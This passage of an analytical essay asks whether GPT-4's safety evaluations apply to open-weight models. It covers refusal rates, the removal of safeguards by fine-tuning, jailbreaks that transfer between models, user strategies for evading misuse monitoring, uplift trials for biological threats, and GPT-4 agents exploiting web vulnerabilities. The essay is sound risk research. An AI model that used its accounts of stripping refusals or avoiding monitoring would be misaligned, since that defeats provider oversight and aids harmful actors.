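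The 82 per cent is a relative reduction, so it could mean a fall from 50 improper answers per 100 disallowed requests to 9, or from 20 to about 4. OpenAI shows the underlying rates only in a bar chart, which includes two GPT-3.5 models, and does not say in the text which of them it compared with GPT-4. The 29 per cent could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If GPT-3.5 gave 60 proper answers in 100, GPT-4 would give about 77 on the first reading and 89 on the second. OpenAI's wording, "29% more often", fits the first reading better.

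OpenAI measured these rates on prompts it chose for their difficulty, so the rates do not describe ordinary conversations. Classifiers and human reviewers judged the answers. OpenAI also aimed the test at the kinds of content it was training the model to avoid, and it used similar classifiers in that training. A model can learn to satisfy such classifiers without becoming equally careful elsewhere. OpenAI conceded that it had built and tested its safeguards mainly in English and from an American point of view.

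RealToxicityPrompts consists of 100,000 snippets of sentences from the web. A model continues each snippet, and its score is the share of continuations that are toxic. GPT-4's score was about a ninth of GPT-3.5's. The snippets are public, so another team can give them to an open-weight model. Outsiders would find the 82 per cent figure much harder to check because the disallowed requests came from OpenAI's internal tests.

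Soon after GPT-4's launch, PopSci's *OpenAI's newest ChatGPT update can still spread conspiracy theories* reported stress tests by a watchdog group and by PopSci staff that cast doubt on OpenAI's claims. A few bad answers cannot refute an average over other prompts, but they confirm OpenAI's own admission that users could still prompt the launched model to break its rules.

### Applying the conditions for transfer

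Most of the findings about what GPT-4 could do meet the condition on safeguards, because the early model had few to remove. Open-weight models have matched GPT-4's general ability since 2024, but each model's knowledge of chemistry or biology must be tested separately.

The testers had weaker means of drawing out GPT-4's capabilities than someone who has a model's weights. The system card excludes custom fine-tuning from its scope, so nobody tried training GPT-4 on specialist material, and most of the findings come from conversation without tools. GPT-4 did poorly when the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources, but the center could not fine-tune the model either, and OpenAI warned that fine-tuning might change the result. A user with the weights of an equally able model could therefore get at least as much from it as the testers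 got from GPT-4. GPT-4's poor attack code is no reason to expect the same of an open-weight model that someone has equipped with tools and trained for the task.

The baseline has also changed. GPT-4 saved hours compared with the search engines of that time. Someone who would otherwise use a free chatbot in 2026 gains less from an open-weight model at GPT-4's level, even if the model answers exactly as GPT-4 did.

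The refusal rates don't meet the condition on safeguards, because refusal training changed which questions GPT-4 would answer but left most of what it knew in place. The best evidence for this is in OpenAI's own documents. The base model and the model with refusal training did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI inferred that GPT-4's ability in exams came mainly from its original training on text. The system card also states that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour, but the underlying capabilities "remain latent".

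The refusal rates also do not apply to unmodified open-weight models, because they reflect how OpenAI trained GPT-4. Another developer could train an equally knowledgeable model to refuse far more or far less, and no general test of ability would reveal the difference.

Toxicity is a partial exception. The people most affected by an insulting chatbot are ordinary users, who do not want to remove its safeguards, so the model's behaviour as released is the right thing to measure. The 0.73 per cent figure applies only to GPT-4, and *DecodingTrust* and other academic studies later tested toxicity under a wider range of instructions. But a low rate on an open-weight model would be informative for people who use it unmodified.

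### How long refusal training lasts

The first public evidence came from Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023 with a chat version trained to refuse harmful requests. By the end of October, Gade and colleagues had removed the safety features from the version with 13 billion weights while keeping its performance. This cost under $200, according to a note in NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's report on open-weight models. That was a tiny fraction of the cost of training such a model, though the figure is now only of historical interest because Llama 2 is old and weak.

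Three years later, the situation looks similar for much stronger models. In a 2026 interview published by RAND, the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, described a study of several open-weight models. Her team found that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of the best models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She said many capable actors could do this. Guerra did not name the models or give a price, so her account supports a general conclusion but not an estimate of the effort required for any particular model.

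There is some disagreement about the largest models. According to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, removing refusals from a frontier model is uncertain and often degrades it. Both accounts could be true, since an alteration can be cheap even if it degrades the model. A malicious user cares about how much ability remains. In the earlier invented example, removing the refusals raised a model's score from 6 per cent to 60, so the alteration would be pointless only if the damage brought the score back down to 6. A smaller loss would still leave the altered model more dangerous than the original.

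Developers can measure this before a release, as OpenAI did when it trained the refusals out of gpt-oss, but few test their open-weight models so thoroughly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 37 model families followed all four of the practices it recommends.

### Attempts to make safeguards last

Researchers have tried to build models that resist such changes. Tamper-resistant training prepares a model so that later fine-tuning brings back the unwanted behaviour slowly, or damages the model in the process. A related approach, unlearning, tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Henderson and colleagues' *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), which NTIA cites, gives the realistic aim in its subtitle: to increase the costs of harmful use.

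Nobody has shown that either approach holds up against a determined user. NTIA wrote that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was limited, and that the protections of closed models might turn out to be significantly stronger. In 2026, Casper and colleagues still listed tamper-resistant training and unlearning as open problems, noting that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. Guerra was more doubtful, and said it was unclear whether developers would ever succeed.

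Part of the difficulty lies in testing. A developer can report only that a safeguard withstood the attacks the developer tried, with the data and computing power used. Null results have the same problem. A useful claim of tamper resistance would have to state which kinds of alteration the safeguard withstood, and with how much data and computing power.

In the work that Casper and colleagues review, filtering the training data has held up better, but it limits a model's knowledge and does little to preserve a behavior such as refusal. A developer may therefore be able to release a model with little knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but has no dependable way to ensure that a released model with extensive knowledge of them will refuse to share it.

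### Closed safeguards also fail

A defender of open weights can reply that this standard is too high, because the safeguards on closed models can be bypassed too. The GPT-4 documents support this objection. OpenAI reported that its training made it harder to elicit harmful answers, "but doing so is still possible", and printed examples of prompts that bypassed the launched model's refusals.

Customers have also weakened the refusals of closed models by fine-tuning them, without relying on clever prompts. Qi and colleagues (2023), whose work Casper and colleagues cite, did this to GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. Zhan and colleagues did the same to GPT-4 in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* (2023), which NTIA cites. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training that uses people's rankings of answers.) If someone can already get harmful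 answers from a closed model, an open-weight model of the same ability adds less risk than its lack of safeguards would suggest.

A provider that hosts a model can still act after its safeguards fail. OpenAI used automatic systems and human reviewers to look for misuse of GPT-4, and it warned, suspended or banned users who kept asking for forbidden content. NTIA adds that a company selling fine-tuning can screen the examples customers send and add others that reinforce safe behaviour. It can also repair or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded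 copies.

The value of this advantage depends on the harm. A fraudster who sends thousands of messages a day needs the model continuously, which gives the provider many chances to notice. Someone who needs one dangerous answer may have it before anybody looks, and banning the account afterwards does not take the information back. Monitoring also finds only what it is built to recognise, so a patient user might avoid detection by spreading innocent-looking questions over weeks.

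Open weights can weaken the safeguards on closed models too. NTIA mentions a method of bypassing Llama 2's refusals that also worked on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. People can test methods unobserved on a model they hold, then use what works on a closed service. The same access lets researchers find and report weaknesses, which NTIA lists among the benefits of open weights.

### How refusal rates vary in 2026

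GPT-4's rates were low for their time, but there was little to compare them with beyond OpenAI's own older models. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, has since tested 52 open and closed models from ten developers on the same questions. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes 542 prompts, which 15 specialists wrote by hand and approved by consensus over three rounds. Of these, 249 ask for the most dangerous information, which a model should give to nobody. Another 149 concern research that a model should discuss only with verified scientists. A general-purpose model should refuse both groups, 398 prompts in all. The remaining 144 are harmless, though some come close to the boundary, and a model should answer them all.

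The least cautious model refused fewer than 10 per cent of the dangerous prompts, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. The accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), reports that only a handful of models came close to the highest rate and that most gave a substantive answer to at least some of the dangerous questions. Strict refusal was still uncommon in a later comparison of 13 models, where Beam ranked second with a score of 64.6 per cent on the dangerous prompts (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

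The models with the highest refusal rates in SecureBio's test were all closed. The open-weight model that refused most often still refused less than half of the dangerous prompts. Removing its remaining refusals would less than double the number of dangerous prompts it answers, whereas removing them from a closed model that refuses 90 per cent would increase the number tenfold. A test of an open-weight model as released may therefore give a result fairly close to its worst case, but only for how many dangerous prompts it answers.

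Models could strictly refuse harmful prompts and still help legitimate biologists. Every model answered at least 75 per cent of the harmless prompts, and many answered all of them. The most cautious models lost a few points, mostly on questions close to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

However, the scores changed over about three months. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused dangerous prompts almost 30 per cent more, with no change on harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused fewer dangerous prompts than before, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. SecureBio traced Gemini's improvement to refusals added in the API, outside the model. If Google published the model's weights, they would not include that improvement. A closed model's refusal rate therefore applies to a service on a particular date, and this was also true of GPT-4's in March 2023.

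SecureBio argues that the best safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. BioTIER alone cannot establish this because it records whether a model answers, but not yet whether the answer is correct or useful. An old model that answers everything with nonsense therefore gets the same low score as a capable one that gives good advice, and many of the models that seldom refused were old or small. The argument also needs evidence that open-weight models' answers would help someone do real harm, which requires testing what people achieve with them.

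## Trials of GPT-4 as an aid to biological threats

A model that answers dangerous questions adds risk only if people achieve more with its answers than without them. Two studies published in January 2024 tried to measure that difference for biological weapons. RAND had small teams plan attacks with and without chatbots, and OpenAI had individuals work on technical questions with and without GPT-4. Neither found a statistically significant difference, and Kapoor and colleagues soon cited both in the debate over open weights. OpenAI's trial is more useful for judging open-weight models because OpenAI named the model and gave some participants a version that did not refuse.

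### How OpenAI ran its trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) studied 100 US citizens and permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check. Fifty were experts with a doctorate in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly split each cohort into two groups of about 25. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use GPT-4.

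OpenAI divided the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote one research task for each. Every participant attempted all five tasks, in random order so that practice would not favour any one of them. Each task concerned a different biological agent and process, so nobody could combine the answers into a plan. OpenAI kept the full list of tasks and the marking scheme private.

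Before the test, participants learned how to get good answers from a language model, how common jailbreaks work and what mistakes to expect, such as invented facts. After the test, an expert from Gryphon with a doctorate in virology marked the written answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the marks, and an automatic marker checked them again. The blinding may have been imperfect because answers written with GPT-4 tended to be longer.

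OpenAI used five measures:

| Measure | What it records | Difference with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (1–10) | Whether the answer includes all the key steps | Experts +0.88, students +0.25 |
| Completeness (1–10) | Whether it includes the details needed for those steps | Experts +0.82, students +0.41 |
| Innovation (1–10) | Whether the participant devised a new approach | No trend; low scores in every group |
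| Time | How long each task took | No evidence of time saved |
| Difficulty (1–10) | The participant's own rating | No significant difference |

None of the differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift in accuracy, too small to be conclusive.

The gain in completeness may be partly an artefact, because language models write long, detailed answers, whereas someone using a search engine may find a detail and recognise its importance but not write it down. The lack of time saving is surprising because expert testers in the GPT-4 system card reported finishing some research hours sooner. But each task in the trial took only 20 to 30 minutes on average, which left little room for a saving of that size.

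An average can also hide a few people moving from a useless answer to a nearly complete one, which is more worrying than a small rise in everyone's score. OpenAI therefore counted how many participants scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences were not significant. For experts, the effect on the total number of high-scoring answers was moderately large. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did about as well as experts who had only the internet. That result is harder to call mild, although the groups were small and OpenAI picked out the two tasks after seeing the results.

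### Why the expert and student gains are hard to compare

The experts gained more than three times as much accuracy as the students, but the two cohorts used different models, so the gap does not show that GPT-4 helps experts more than beginners. The students had the standard GPT-4, equivalent to the snapshot gpt-4-0613, while the experts had a research-only "helpful-only" version that answered dangerous questions directly. OpenAI considered this version too sensitive to give to the students, and the experts used it at a secure site with their phones confiscated.

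The difference in safeguards could explain some of the gap. OpenAI observed students spending a fair amount of time trying to get around refusals. An automatic search for typical refusal wording flagged 30 conversations among the students (about 10 per cent) and 3 among the experts (about 1 per cent), though these counts include a few technical errors. The difference was smaller when GPT-4 classified the responses, with 28 problems among the students and 17 among the experts.

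Expertise could also explain some of the difference, since the experts asked more detailed questions. Other changes in the research-only model could have contributed too, as it wrote longer lists and cited sources more readily, including some that did not exist. But about half the students used language models every day outside the trial and very few of the experts did, which should have favoured the students. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing them with the experts.

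OpenAI's trial could not separate the two explanations because it had no students using the research-only model and no experts using the standard one. The missing student group matters more for open-weight models, since a person with modest training could realistically have a model that never refuses.

### What groups of 25 can reveal

The statistical power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that researchers will detect four times in five is approximately

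d ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Here d is the difference between the group averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, and adding 0.84 raises the chance of passing it from 50 to 80 per cent. With 25 people in each group, d is 0.79, and an exact calculation for small samples gives 0.81.

OpenAI used one-sided tests, which check only for an improvement and so detect somewhat smaller effects. It then applied a Bonferroni correction, which reduces false positives when researchers run many tests. Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons, while accuracy alone makes 10. If the model has no effect, two or three of 50 tests at the 5 per cent level will appear significant by chance. The correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so a result must be much stronger to count as significant.

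The table shows how much difference the choice makes for groups of 25:

| Test | Smallest effect found 80% of the time | Chance of finding a true effect of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, 5 per cent | 0.81 | 41% |
| One-sided, 5 per cent | 0.71 | 54% |
| One-sided, corrected for 10 comparisons | 1.00 | 19% |
| One-sided, corrected for 50 comparisons | 1.17 | 8% |

An effect of half a standard deviation would be substantial, moving an average participant past about 69 per cent of the people working without the model. With a correction for 10 comparisons, OpenAI would have missed an effect of that size about four times in five.

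The same problem appears when the result is expressed in points. Suppose, for illustration, that individual accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The experts' gain of 0.88 would then have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.1 to 1.9, so GPT-4 might have made no difference to their scores or added almost two points out of ten. The interval for the students would run from about −0.8 to 1.3. On these numbers, the gap between the two cohorts could easily be due to chance rather than to safeguards or expertise.

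A larger trial would narrow these intervals. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups 80% of the time takes 64 people per group, or 256 in a trial with four groups, using a two-sided test not corrected for multiple comparisons. OpenAI stopped at 100 participants partly because of cost and partly because every participant learns something about making biological threats. If several companies repeat such trials on every new model, more people will have that knowledge. The trials therefore carry a small risk, which increases with sample size.

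### The dispute over significance

*OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a forum post published soon after the trial, concluded that current models had no strong effect on people's ability to create biological weapons. It acknowledged that the sample was too small to reveal small effects and that GPT-4's safeguards had probably held the students back. In an objection later added to the post, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, claimed that OpenAI had underestimated the effect by using the wrong statistical methods, and that a method such as the t-test would have shown a significant result.

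OpenAI did use t-tests, and the disagreement is over its correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and had not applied the correction. Walsh (2024), in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, identified the correction as the main objection to the report. Walsh wrote that the results would have been significant without it. That claim goes further than OpenAI's footnote, which covers only total accuracy.

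Both approaches can be defended. If OpenAI had named total accuracy as its main measure before collecting any data, it could have tested that measure once and reported the result without correction. If it had picked a favourable result from dozens of comparisons, that result would have meant little without correction. But a Bonferroni correction is designed to prevent false alarms, and OpenAI wanted what it called a tripwire, an early warning of danger. A missed warning could do far more harm than a false one.

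OpenAI itself wrote that common statistical methods are designed to minimise false positives, and that false negatives may be much more harmful when the question is whether a model is dangerous. It also said that nobody yet knew how large an uplift would count as a meaningful increase in risk. The correction affects whether the experts' 0.88-point gain counts as statistically significant, not the estimate itself. The estimate suggests a modest gain for people who could already do much of the work, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

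Walsh also objected to the scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no points for later steps in that category, so someone who made one mistake at the start and got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI's reason was that failing a basic step would make the later ones impossible. That makes sense for predicting whether a person would succeed alone, but the scores could fail to reflect real help with the later steps. In practice, a person who makes an early mistake can notice it, ask again and continue.

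Walsh also wrote that OpenAI had tested a single scenario, which might not represent others. This criticism is less convincing, because OpenAI reports that the five tasks involved five different agents and processes. Five fixed questions are still a narrow sample of what an attacker might ask.

### How far OpenAI's result applies to open weights

The expert half of the trial meets the condition on safeguards, which is unusual among studies of GPT-4. The experts used a model that answered without refusing, much like an open-weight model with its refusals removed. The student half doesn't meet the condition, because students lost time on refusals that an altered open-weight model would not have given. Their gain of 0.25 points may therefore underestimate the help such a model would provide, even if it were no more capable than GPT-4.

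Neither half meets the condition on elicitation. For security reasons, OpenAI gave participants GPT-4 without tools, so it could not browse the web or run code, and OpenAI acknowledged that tools could make it considerably more useful. Nobody fine-tuned the model on specialist material. Someone with a model's weights could add tools and fine-tune it. Participants also worked alone, although groups have carried out some past attacks. Participants with GPT-4 did not have to use it, and a small share never did. This could make the uplift look smaller than it would be for someone determined to use the model, though attackers may also ignore useful tools.

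The five-hour limit probably mattered less than it seems, because most participants stopped when they thought they were done. The median participant finished in just over three hours, and only 2 of the 100 ran out of time. However, someone with months to work could return to the model after each failure, which no written test captures.

The trial may also overstate the danger, because it tested written answers and included no laboratory work. People with a good answer would still need equipment, materials and manual skill. OpenAI found that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected, and reasoned that other obstacles probably matter more, since biological attacks remain rare. If so, even a large improvement in written answers might barely change the number of people capable of an attack.

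The baseline has also changed, as it has for the system card's findings. OpenAI disqualified control-group participants who used any generative AI, including the AI features that search engines were then introducing. That was a sensible way to isolate GPT-4's contribution, but few people in 2026 would work without such help.

OpenAI's estimate therefore roughly indicates what an expert could get from an open-weight model at GPT-4's level through conversation alone. It does not set an upper limit on the help such a model could give, and it has very little bearing on the much stronger open-weight models of 2026.

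### RAND's teams

RAND's study, by Mouton and colleagues, gave participants more freedom. According to Walsh, the researchers recruited 15 teams of three to play attackers. Each team received one of four scenarios and had to plan how to cause harm using biology. All the teams could use the internet. In each scenario, one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot, neither of which RAND named. Outside experts then scored the plans.

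Scores did not differ significantly between teams with a chatbot and teams without one, and the experts did not consider any of the plans likely to succeed. RAND announced that language models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh thought this might overstate the result, since the teams had only written plans. He made the same complaint about OpenAI's conclusion, because finding information is not the same as making a weapon.

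RAND's study had even less statistical power than OpenAI's. Each team produced one plan, so the sample was 15 plans, not 45 people. Eight teams used a chatbot, one for each combination of two chatbots and four scenarios. Even if the other seven had all been clean controls, the difference between the groups would have had to be roughly 1.5 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The actual comparison had even less power, because at least one of those seven teams was a special case.

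Partway through the study, RAND's researchers noticed that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safeguards, so they added a team with long experience of language models, which they called the "black cell". Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that a team's composition appeared to explain more of the variation in scores than its access to a language model did.

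The black cell's score is relevant to open-weight models but hard to interpret. If the team did well because it could get around refusals, the safeguards had been suppressing the other teams' results, and teams with an altered open-weight model might also have done better. But Walsh notes that the members were also adept at interpreting the academic literature about language models, and they may have been better planners than the other teams. RAND had only one such team, so it could not separate these explanations.

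OpenAI suggested several reasons why its estimate was somewhat higher than RAND's. Its experts had a model that did not refuse requests, its sample was larger, its participants worked alone and for much less time, and the two studies used different tasks and marking schemes. The difference in refusals would also affect how well RAND's result applies to open-weight models, because RAND's teams used models with safeguards that a person with the weights could remove.

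Walsh also questioned who should run such trials. A company that tests its own product has a conflict of interest, while independent researchers may be unable to get a version without refusals. With an open-weight model, a university or research institute can make its own helpful-only version and use it to test the student group missing from OpenAI's trial.

### Early tests with open weights

Before either trial, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice et al., 2023) described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students from outside the sciences spent an hour asking chatbots for help with causing a pandemic. The chatbots discussed pandemic pathogens with them and provided relevant information. OpenAI cites the exercise among the evidence that models like GPT-4 can share information about biological threats. No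 comparison group tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise did not show that chatbots made the information easier to get.

Gopal and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the classroom exercise, then tested an open-weight model in their 2023 paper *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Hackathon participants typed openly malicious requests into Meta's safeguarded version of Llama 2-70B and, at the same time, into a version that Gopal and colleagues had fine-tuned not to refuse. Meta's version usually rejected the requests, while the altered one gave some participants nearly all of the key information that the organisers had asked them to find.

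Because the two versions came from the same model, the contrast is good evidence that refusal training had blocked access to knowledge the model still contained. Llama 2-70B was much weaker than GPT-4, so a stronger model altered in the same way would probably answer at least as well, unless its developer had filtered the relevant material out of its training data.

The hackathon could not establish marginal risk, however, because it had no comparison group that used only the internet. OpenAI later found that a quick search could turn up such information, which suggests that some participants might have found the same facts without a model. Gopal and colleagues also relied on the organisers' judgement of what counted as key information. Someone who has all of that information may still have no idea how to put it into practice.

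Before releasing Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Meta ran an uplift study that included the missing control group. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the study, which had a design similar to OpenAI's and RAND's. Pairs of people had six hours to plan a fictional biological or chemical attack. The control pairs had only the internet, while the others also had a Llama 3 model with web search and the ability to run code. Participants ranged from people with no formal training to people with some scientific or operational experience. Specialists scored the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift from either the 70-billion-weight model or the 405-billion-weight one.

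Meta's study improved on OpenAI's by giving participants the tools that OpenAI had withheld. Because Llama 3.1-405B was about as capable as GPT-4, Meta's study is also the closest thing to a repetition of the GPT-4 trials on an open-weight model. The agreement between the three studies is some evidence that chatbots of that generation did not transform people's ability to plan an attack in a few hours, since a very large effect would probably have appeared in at least one of them. But three underpowered studies can all miss the same moderate effect, so their null results together do not rule one out. Their scores cannot simply be pooled either, because the studies used different tasks, teams and scales.

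Six hours of testing in a configuration Meta chose did not establish an upper limit on what people could do with Llama 3.1 after its release.

### Stronger models and missing trials

RAND returned to the subject in 2026, when it tested several open-weight models. Guerra described them as comparable in capability to the best models and easy to strip of their safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly places GLM-5.2 a few months behind the leading closed models on capability and far behind them on safety.

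Guerra's account compares models with one another but does not compare people working with and without them, so it cannot replace the 2024 trials. In the same interview with RAND, she said that getting information from a model was one small step on a long path. An attacker would still have to obtain materials, then make, test and release an agent, and each step has its own obstacles. She called current evaluations snapshots because nobody can easily test the whole path.

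This is also why she wants defences at several points, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and systems that detect misuse early. These would work the same way whether an attacker had learned from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. She thought model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state programme.

Not every open-weight model has matched the best closed ones in biology. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that gpt-oss, even after malicious fine-tuning, fell short of the company's closed model o3. This comparison also used test questions, so neither it nor Guerra's account can show how much the models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

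### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes the few earlier studies that put people in a laboratory with a language model as pilots with ten or fewer participants, studies of short tasks, or both. As a result, nobody knew whether a beginner could get practical results with the help of leading models, even though those models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and of troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

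Hong and colleagues report a far larger trial, which the organisation Active Site ran in 2025. Over eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked independently on practical tasks that together represented a dual-use procedure. Active Site randomly gave some of them access to language models and the others access to only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance and fixed their statistical analysis before learning which results came from which group. Independent assessors judged the outcomes. These precautions prevent the kind of argument that followed OpenAI's trial, where critics could object to a choice made during the analysis.

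Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some people took this as confirmation that a text-based assistant cannot make up for a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from practice. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

Even the largest public trial of its kind was too small to reliably detect a modest rise in the success rate. It compared 77 people using language models with 76 using only the internet. To take hypothetical rates, researchers would detect a rise from 20 to 40 per cent about four times in five with groups of this size. They would detect a rise from 20 to 30 per cent only about three times in ten, though that increase could matter a great deal for a dangerous procedure.

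In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a closer look at why the participants with language models had failed. They went through laboratory notebooks and transcripts of conversations with the models. They began with a task in which participants first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then carry out the work by hand.

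In the original analysis, the manual part had looked like the main obstacle. Of the 77 people in the language-model group, 60 requested materials, and the original researchers recorded 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21 per cent) succeeded. The other 44 seemed to have known what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

The notebooks showed, however, that many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified everyone by what they had used in their final attempt and found that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong materials, including the four whom the original analysis had already counted. Another four had the right materials but used the wrong method. This left 29 people whose final attempt could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41 per cent,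 which is about twice the rate that the original figures implied. More than half of the 44 apparent failures of manual skill were attempts that could not have worked.

The figure of 41 per cent is probably an overestimate. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab, so the others might not have matched that rate even with perfect advice. The calculation also covers only the group with language models. Whether better advice would have produced an uplift depends on how often people with only the internet made the right choice, because a model adds nothing to a decision people can already make without it.

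Rodriguez and colleagues attribute some of the failures to the models, which often gave incorrect advice, especially in response to poorly written prompts. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and handle poor prompts much better. To improve elicitation, OpenAI trained its participants to ask good questions and RAND brought in a team of experienced users, but such training is less valuable when a model can answer poorly written prompts well.

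It also weakens the case for applying the trial's null result to current open-weight models. Kimi K2.6 slightly outscores GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, so it is probably better, at least in general ability, than the models participants used in mid-2025. The result could still hold for such a model if the novices failed mainly for lack of manual skill, but it could already be out of date if they failed because of bad advice. The reanalysis found both kinds of failure, with 31 people making a wrong choice before the manual work and 17 failing after making the right one. Better advice could have helped the 31 directly, though some of them might still have failed later. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with newer models could find a greater uplift, but they tested the models' advice and have not yet given it to new participants.

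## Tests of GPT-4 agents on security vulnerabilities

Hacking is easier to test than biology, because a model can carry out a whole attack on a copy of a vulnerable system. In early 2024, a group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign ran such tests, giving the same tasks to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models. GPT-4 succeeded at most of the tasks, and the open-weight models failed at all of them. Most other risk studies of the period tested only closed models, so anyone applying their findings to open-weight models has to estimate how those models would have done.

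### Two sets of 15 tasks

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built test websites, isolated from the internet, with 15 security flaws. They rated four of the flaws easy, six medium and five hard. Each task had a goal, such as stealing a user's private information, and the model had to work out which kind of flaw the site had. It could use a web browser, a command line, a Python interpreter and six public documents about web hacking. The researchers prompted it to be creative, follow promising approaches to the end and try something else after a failure.

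Each model had five attempts at each flaw, with a limit of ten minutes per attempt. Fang and colleagues counted a flaw as exploited if any of the five attempts worked, because a real attacker needs to succeed only once.

Two months later, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, moved on to flaws in real software. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that the owner of a particular system has not yet fixed. They reproduced 15 of these flaws in an isolated environment. Fourteen came from the CVE database, a public catalogue of security flaws, and one came from an academic paper. The catalogue rated 8 of the 15 as high or critical severity. This time the model received the catalogue's description of the flaw and could also search the web.

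| Model | Websites: flaws exploited | Websites: successful attempts | Known flaws exploited | Known flaws: successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11 of 15 (73%) | 43% | 13 of 15 (87%) | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 3% | 0 of 15 | 0% |
| Each of eight open-weight models | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0 of 15 | 0% |

GPT-4 did far worse without the catalogue description, when it had to find the flaw first. It correctly identified 5 of the 15 known flaws but exploited only one of them.

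In the first study, Fang and colleagues estimated that a successful attack by a GPT-4 agent cost about $10, compared with roughly $80 for a human specialist. In the second, they estimated about $9 for the agent and roughly $25 for the specialist. They presented these figures only as rough indications because they had guessed from their own experience how long a specialist would take.

### Why the open models scored zero

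The open-weight models included Llama 2-70B, Mixtral 8x7B and a model based on Yi-34B, and were at best about as capable as GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 did hardly any better on the tests, so the open-weight models' limited general capability probably explains most of their zero scores.

Most of the open models could not use the tools properly. The exception was OpenChat 3.5, a small model with 7 billion weights. It used the tools correctly and tried the right kind of attack in about a quarter of its attempts, but it did not adjust the attack to the website's responses. Fang and colleagues expected open models to become capable of hacking websites with further tuning, but they did not test this, so the study does not meet the condition on elicitation for the open models.

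The setup may also have favoured GPT-4. The OpenAI models ran on OpenAI's Assistants API, an agent-building service that handled planning and tool use, while the open models ran on a general-purpose framework.

Elicitation made a large difference even to GPT-4. When Fang and colleagues removed the six documents and the detailed instructions, its success rate on the websites fell from 73 per cent to 13 per cent. A team that had tested GPT-4 only without these aids could have concluded that it could barely hack.

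With only 15 tasks, a score of zero is also imprecise. A model that could exploit 18 per cent of such flaws would still score zero on a random set of 15 about one time in 20. The study therefore shows a clear difference between GPT-4 and the open models, but it can't show whether the open models differ from GPT-3.5.

### Objections and partial answers

The security researcher Chris Rohlf made the most detailed criticism in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). He objected that the first study did not compare GPT-4 with existing tools, some of which had automated similar attacks for years. He also pointed to its test on live websites. Fang and colleagues had picked about 50 that looked old and poorly maintained, and GPT-4 found a flaw in only one, which held no personal information.

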